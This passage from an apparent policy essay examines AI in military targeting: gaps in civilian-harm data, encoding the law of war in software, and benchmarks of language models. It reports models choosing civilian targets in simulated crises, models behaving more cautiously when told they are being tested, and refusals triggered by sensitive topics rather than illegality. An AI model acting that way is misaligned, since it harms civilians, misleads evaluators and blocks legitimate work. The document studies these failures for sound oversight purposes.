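There is already good evidence that some armies apply the rules less carefully. *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) quotes Laurent Gisel, who leads the ICRC's work on the law of warfare, as saying that AI is "amplifying the violation of the law". Gisel's judgement is informed, but the article gives no figures that separate the effect of AI from the effect of commanders' decisions.

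### Less information since 2025

The United States has weakened the offices that could help answer these questions. The Trump administration tried to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and guidance to reduce civilian deaths. A defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the administration needed Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. Hegseth also cut the wider programme for reducing civilian harm.

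In 2025, US Africa Command also stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. It announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first 11 months of 2026, a record, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Researchers who want to repeat the Airwars comparison with today's software now have many more strikes to study but less official information about each.

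### What would allow a real test

Armed forces would have to compare attacks that used AI with similar attacks that did not. They have no reliable baseline for this. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, describe grave American errors, including a 2019 attack that killed dozens of women and children, but a list of known mistakes does not give the error rate of human analysts. For a useful comparison, an army would need to disclose:

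- which strikes used AI, and whether it found, identified or located the target or helped to choose the weapon
- the rules in force at the time, including the required certainty and the permitted number of civilian deaths
- how long officers reviewed each target and which independent sources they checked
- the expected and actual civilian harm, assessed in the same way for every strike
- the strikes that officers rejected or cancelled, and why.

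Suppose two commands loosen their rules on the same day, and civilian deaths rise from 40 to 60 per 100 strikes in both. One command then receives new software, and its rate falls to 50 while the other's remains at 60. If the commands are otherwise similar, the software has probably prevented about ten deaths per 100 strikes. But if it also enables the first command to carry out 300 strikes instead of 100, total deaths there rise from 60 to 150. Researchers would need both the death rate and the total number of deaths to judge the software's effect.

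Introducing software to similar units at different times would make this comparison possible, but Maven reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in the same month, according to Manson. The risk of helping an enemy is a fair reason to withhold details of a current operation, but a weak reason to withhold totals from campaigns that ended years ago. For recent strikes, an army could give the full records to independent investigators with security clearance and let them publish the error rates.

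## Whether AI systems could be built to respect these categories

Designers could build targeting software to keep much of the data that researchers need to measure AI's effect on civilians. They could also build it to look for reasons not to attack and to leave people off a target list when the evidence is weak. How far the software can comply with the law depends on what it has to recognise. A red cross on a roof is visible from the air, but sensors don't record a person's intent, such as why a man photographed a convoy.

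### What software can recognise

| Legal category | Example | How hard it is to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Protected signs | A red cross on an ambulance | Easiest, because the sign has a fixed shape and colour |
| Listed sites | A hospital or school in a register | Easy while the register is up to date |
| Visible conduct | Firing a mortar, or surrendering | Possible in a clear image, though one movement can have several meanings |
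| Function | Fighting for an armed group, or treating its wounded | Hard, because different roles can leave the same data |
| Causation and purpose | Photographing a convoy | Hard, because they depend on why someone took the photograph and what others do with it |
| Doubt | A man with a score of 80 | Easy to express as a number, but hard to say which number is enough |

Ordinary schools have no emblem under the Geneva Conventions, so software has to find them through a register, a map or clues such as a playground.

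Conduct is harder to recognise than a sign. An image of a man holding a rifle does not prove that he is a fighter, because in some countries most men own one, and medics may carry one too. Surrender is easier to recognise because people signal it on purpose, by raising their hands or a white flag. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) cites trials of technology that identifies people who are surrendering. A wounded fighter is also protected if he needs medical care and commits no hostile act, but footage of him lying still cannot show whether he is hurt, asleep or waiting in ambush.

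Vestner considers two of the ICRC's three tests for direct participation, harm and causation, to be objectively observable, and finds only the third, belligerent nexus, difficult because it is closely tied to what the person seems to intend. But causation is harder to observe than Vestner suggests. A drone may film a civilian photographing a tank, but the footage won't show whether the other army used the photograph in a specific strike.

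### From Arkin's governor to a law of numbers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known early attempt to build the law of war into a machine. In the late 2000s, with funding from the US Army, Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. It sat between the software that proposed shots and the weapon. The governor blocked a shot if any stored rule forbade it or if no rule of engagement called for it. If the shot passed both checks, the governor searched for the weapon and aiming point that would harm the fewest civilians while achieving the mission.

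The robot held its fire unless a rule positively supported the shot, which was a sound default. The weakness was that the governor applied its rules to labels that came from elsewhere. In the simulations Arkin used to demonstrate the design, the programmers decided who was a fighter. If a database describes a school as part of a naval base, such a governor applies the rules for naval bases and allows the strike.

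The American law professor Ashley Deeks discussed the problem of translating the law into code in *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). Programmers need quantities, but the law uses qualitative words such as "feasible" and "excessive", so someone has to convert those words into quantities.

Vestner expects this conversion to change the law. An army that programs the rule of doubt must choose a level of certainty, such as 80 per cent, and statistical thresholds would gradually replace the standard of the reasonable commander. Soldiers who work without AI may then adopt the same numbers, since one set of rules is simpler for an army than two. Armies already use computer tools to estimate how many civilians a strike will kill, although Human Rights Watch and others have argued that the targeting rules cannot be quantified. Vestner sees a benefit in making states spell out what they now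 leave vague, though states may avoid agreeing on common numbers to keep their freedom of action.

The result of a proportionality calculation depends heavily on who chooses the numbers. Vestner describes a computer model that assigns weights to civilian harm and military advantage and compares them. Suppose an army values the destruction of a depot at 60 points and gives the attack an even chance of success, so the expected advantage is 30 points. It also expects four civilian deaths. At 5 points per death, the harm is 20 and the attack may proceed, but at 10 points per death, the harm is 40 and the attack is excessive. The model makes the comparison consistent, but the treaties do not provide the weights.

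Expressing a legal rule in numbers can also replace the rule instead of clarifying it. Vestner finds it plausible that armies will infer direct participation in hostilities from a person's observable behaviour, and compares this to signature strikes. An army would then be measuring behaviour as a proxy because the legal test is too hard to measure.

### Pass or fail tests for protected emblems

Just Security's 2026 proposal *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* starts with the easiest category, people and objects that bear protective emblems. International law recognises the red cross, red crescent and red crystal as such emblems, and intentionally attacking people or objects that bear them is a war crime. According to Just Security, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise these emblems or aid workers, and the emblems appear to be missing from the data developers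 use to train military models.

Under the proposal, the Pentagon's testers would show a system scenes that contain a protected emblem, and the system would fail if it recommended a strike. A regional commander would have to confirm that the system had passed tests for the region's aid organisations and civilian conditions before using it. The ICRC would lead a working group to set standards for the training data.

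Testers would need many scenes, including some in which the emblem is dusty, half hidden or filmed at night. If a system never recommends a strike in 300 random trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Just Security cites no measurements of how well current systems do.

Emblem recognition would probably not have prevented any of the four deadly strikes that the proposal opens with. The car in Kabul in 2021 and the school in Minab had no protective emblem. Just Security mentions none on the car that an Israeli missile hit near the Lebanese border in November 2023, killing a grandmother and her three granddaughters. The World Central Kitchen convoy that Israel struck in April 2024 carried only the charity's own logo, which the Israeli army later said its drone operators could not see in the dark. The charity had told the army the convoy's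 route in advance, so a shared record of that route would have been more useful than a better camera.

Emblem tests are still worth having because they are cheap and would protect hospitals and ambulances, but to help most aid workers they would also have to cover the logos of many organisations. A protected unit could also transmit a signal. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) distinguishes this from relying on the attacker to recognise a painted sign. A signal works at night and through smoke, but it also reveals the unit's position to an enemy that ignores the law.

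### How language models respond to unlawful requests

US forces use a language model in Maven, so it matters whether such models recognise an unlawful request. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, put 322 openly unlawful requests to eight models, including one for advice on disguising fighters as civilians. Refusal rates ranged from 89 per cent for Mistral Large to 100 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many refusals were curt. OpenAI's o3-mini gave an explanation in only 8 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adding a general instruction about the law to each conversation raised GPT-4o's rate of explained refusals from 36 to 92 per cent. The models were less reliable when a request used technical language or asked for computer code.

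These requests were obviously illegal, but an officer who asks a model to rank a thousand people by their resemblance to known fighters does not mention attacking civilians.

Models may also choose an unlawful action that they would refuse to help someone else carry out. GPT-4o refused 99 per cent of the requests from Mavi and colleagues, but it struck a purely civilian target in about a third of its simulated crises in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall 2025). In each of the paper's 90 simulations, one model played six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, it chose up to three actions per country from a menu of 30 that included strikes on a refugee camp and a hospital. Llama 3.1 chose at least one civilian target in two-thirds of its simulations and Gemini 2.5 in one-sixth. The average expected death toll of strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the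 first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

The behaviour was less common than those shares suggest. GPT-4o averaged 1.5 civilian strikes per simulation, out of as many as 252 actions. Drinkall acknowledges that half the actions the models could choose from were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human players for comparison. But the strikes still matter because the models chose them even though the list described the targets as civilian.

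*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know the rules, using 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military rules on the law of war, the use of force and ethics. The models' average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent, with weaker results on questions about moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. The answers to some questions are easy to guess. In one published example, about a strike likely to kill 15 civilians, both wrong answers are absolute, one forbidding all civilian deaths and the other permitting them without restriction.

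Applying the rules is harder. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the plans that nine models produced for 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Three language models marked the plans against checklists written by experts in military law.

| Model | Scenarios refused | Legal limits identified | Compliant decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
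| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 70.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 30.2% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 28.7% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

The last three are small models that can run on a laptop, which makes them attractive to troops without a reliable connection. When the researchers compressed Llama-3.2-3B, its compliance fell to 7.5 per cent.

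Li and colleagues conclude that a model's refusals are unrelated to its compliance. This is true of the three strongest models, where the one that refused least complied most. But across all nine models, the small ones refused least and also complied least. The locations of the refused scenarios are better evidence for the conclusion. The three strongest models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. This suggests that the models were reacting more to sensitive topics than to illegality.

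Most worryingly, when the researchers removed much of the information from a scenario, the models tended to base their plans on whatever was left, such as troop numbers, instead of becoming more cautious or asking for more information. When reports contradicted each other, the models often followed one and ignored the rest. The law requires caution when there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian.

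Two findings are useful to designers. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by about four percentage points on average. In a check on 27 scenarios, models' verdicts on legality matched those of human experts 89 per cent of the time when the models used a lawyer's checklist, and 71 per cent without it. But the three models that marked the main test were also among the nine that took it, so each helped to mark its own plans.

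### What the test scores leave out

A model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence that said this was a test of the model's alignment with human values lowered the average from 21 to 7, and all 20 models became less willing. The likelihood of success had been the strongest influence on 17 of them, but with the added sentence, civilian deaths became the strongest influence on 12. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, and there was no clear evidence that they gave more weight to civilian deaths overall. Chupilkin did not test targeting, but the result is a reason to distrust any safety score from a test in which the model is told the purpose.

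High scores on multiple-choice questions may also overstate a model's ability to reason about law. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, tested models on realistic scenarios in human rights law, and their overall scores ranged from 34 to 58 per cent. A model's answer may also depend on who the parties are. In an example from *Poli-Bias* (2026), a bomb aimed at one suspected militant kills 106 civilians. A model called this a severe violation whether the attacker was Saudi Arabia or Yemen, but it began by questioning the premise only when the attacker was Yemen. This example shows why testers should swap the parties, although it does not establish a bias on its own.

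None of these tests measures whether a model can tell a civilian from a fighter. The researchers described the facts in words, so a hospital was called a hospital. In a real pipeline, it might appear as a large building with many vehicles and a strong radio signal. A model could score 100 per cent on all of these tests and still approve a strike like the one in Minab, where the error was in the database.

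### Avoiding clear violations and applying the law

Some legal scholars want AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, to obey the law even when the user orders them to break it. The idea resembles a soldier's duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reviews one such proposal, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues. The paper describes the refusals measured by Mavi and colleagues as encouraging but fragile.

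According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), designers could aim for a system that complies with the content of the law, or for one that also reasons as lawyers do and accepts the law as a standard for its own actions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that compliance includes carrying out positive duties as well as avoiding forbidden acts, and that this is already difficult to achieve in today's agents.

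A system could avoid many clear violations by blocking every strike on a marked hospital. To apply the law, it would also have to decide whether the hospital had lost its protection because fighters were shooting from it, whether they had ignored a warning, and whether the expected deaths of patients would be excessive. The evidence supports the more modest aim of avoiding clear violations. Models already recognise most openly unlawful requests, but disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations that Li and colleagues found, and even the strongest models sometimes misjudged it.

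An AI system can also fail to apply the law by refusing to act, because the duty to verify requires an attacker to take active steps. If an officer asks whether there is a school beside a target and the software declines to discuss military matters, any children there are at greater risk.

### A design that starts from civilian status

A realistic design would therefore block the clearest violations and give people the information they need to judge the rest. For example, software that proposes people and buildings for an army to attack could record each one as civilian by default, and not allow age, sex or presence in a dangerous area to change that. This would put the rule of doubt into practice. The drone crew in Uruzgan would have had to enter evidence other than age and sex to change the passengers' status. That would not have stopped a crew who believed they had seen a rifle, but it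 would have shown the commander how little other evidence they had.

Each nomination must also state the legal ground for the attack, which serves the principle of distinction. The table shows how this could work. The law does not set the review periods, so the army would have to choose and justify them.

| Legal ground | Evidence the system requires | When the evidence expires |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a state's armed forces | Uniform, service record or captured roster | On signs of surrender, injury or discharge |
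| Member of an armed group with a combat role | Evidence of what this person does for the group | After 60 days, unless new evidence arrives |
| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | An act that is under way, including travel to and from it | When the act ends |
| Building in military use | A recent observation of that use | After a few days, or on any sign of civilian use |

Lavender reportedly flagged rescuers, but an analyst using this system would find no ground in the table that covers rescue work. The system would also keep the mortar man and the medic, whose phone records match, off the list until someone has evidence of what each man does. This is a military disadvantage, because the mortar man may fire again before anyone films him.

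Expiry dates help an army meet its duty to verify and respect the treaty's time limit on the loss of civilian protection. Suppose an army is 95 per cent sure that a man has a combat role, and 3 per cent of the group's fighters leave each month. After three months without new evidence, it should be about 87 per cent sure, and after a year about 66 per cent. For buildings, even a one-year limit would have suspended the decade-old Minab entry until an analyst looked at a recent image.

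Patterns learned from an earlier war can also go out of date. Just Security suggests that software built to detect car bombs may have flagged the water containers in Kabul and Lebanon, although it has no evidence that this happened.

The software searches for signs of civilian use before it nominates a target, to help meet the duties of constant care and verification. It checks sources that were not used for the nomination, such as public maps, lists of aid offices and recent images. In Kabul, checking the addresses where Zemari Ahmadi stopped might have revealed the aid organisation he worked for.

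A similar search can help with proportionality by estimating indirect harm. Geairon's *Deciding under algorithms*, a 2026 post on the ICRC's blog, gives the example of an electrical substation that supplies both an army and a city. A model of the power grid could estimate how long a blackout would last and which hospitals and water pumps would fail. An army with such a tool could hardly claim that these effects were unforeseeable. But Geairon warns that the output can look more precise than it is. Data on a war zone often omit improvised repairs and the informal routes by which aid arrives, so harm missing from the model may still occur.

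Searching for civilians also requires data about them, possibly including the phone locations that an army could use to choose targets. One safeguard is to separate this search from targeting by having it return only a warning, such as "about 40 phones in this building", without names or phone numbers that an analyst could follow up.

The software must also be able to decline to rank a person when no legal ground fits, when sources conflict, or when the person's data look unlike anything in the training examples, as a displaced family's might. This too serves the rule of doubt. A fixed rule outside the language model should make this decision, given how the models in WARBENCH handled contradictory reports. With that rule in place, lowering the cut-off to find more targets, as Lavender's users reportedly did, could not add anyone whose record lacked a legal ground.

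Finally, the system keeps a record of every nomination, including the evidence, the software version, the cut-off, the people who changed or approved anything, and how long they had the file open. This helps a state investigate attacks and answer for violations. Geairon points out that judging afterwards whether an attack complied with the law requires tracing how people interpreted and weighed the information. US Central Command said it did not know what part AI played in the 2024 strikes in Iraq, which such a record would have shown.

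### How the design could fail

Engineers cannot fully test such a system, because nobody has a reliable list of who is a civilian in a war zone, but they can test parts of it. Schools and hospitals are easy to confirm, and an army can check how often the software wrongly flags people whose civilian status is well established, such as vetted aid workers, journalists and doctors. If it flags many of them, the army has good reason not to use it. A low error rate is weaker evidence, because a taxi driver or a fighter's cousin may resemble a fighter more than a vetted aid worker does. The legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt also reduces the problem, since the system needs evidence that someone is a target, not proof that anyone is a civilian.

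An enemy could exploit the system by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks or planting false data. Misusing the emblem is illegal, but that may not stop an armed group that is losing. The design limits the damage by treating a protected sign as a reason for an officer to look more closely, not as permanent immunity. If a drone has filmed men loading shells into a marked truck, the officer can weigh that evidence. Some fighters will still escape during this review. Just Security argues that one side's crimes do not release the other from its duty to protect civilians.

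The army that buys the software may pose a greater risk than the enemy. It can lower the cut-off, extend the expiry dates or switch off the search for civilians, and it may prefer a product that never refuses a request. Johns and colleagues count every refusal in their test as a failure to distinguish lawful conduct from prohibited violence. That makes sense for questions about the content of the law, because a soldier who asks how to treat a prisoner needs an answer. If a buyer applied the same standard to requests to rank people on weak evidence, it would reject the systems that best follow the rule of doubt. Designers can make changes to the settings harder to hide by requiring a named officer to approve each one and sending a copy of the record to an inspector outside the chain of command, but an army that controls the code can remove these measures.

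The law is also disputed, so designers must either choose one reading or have the software show the disagreement. The software could report, for example, that an armed group's cook may be a target under the American membership test but is a civilian under the ICRC's. A commander would then know that the attack's legality depends on a contested reading of the law, and allies who use the ICRC's narrower test could refuse to take part. Governments may not want a record of these reports, because it would show how many of their targets were lawful only under the broader test.
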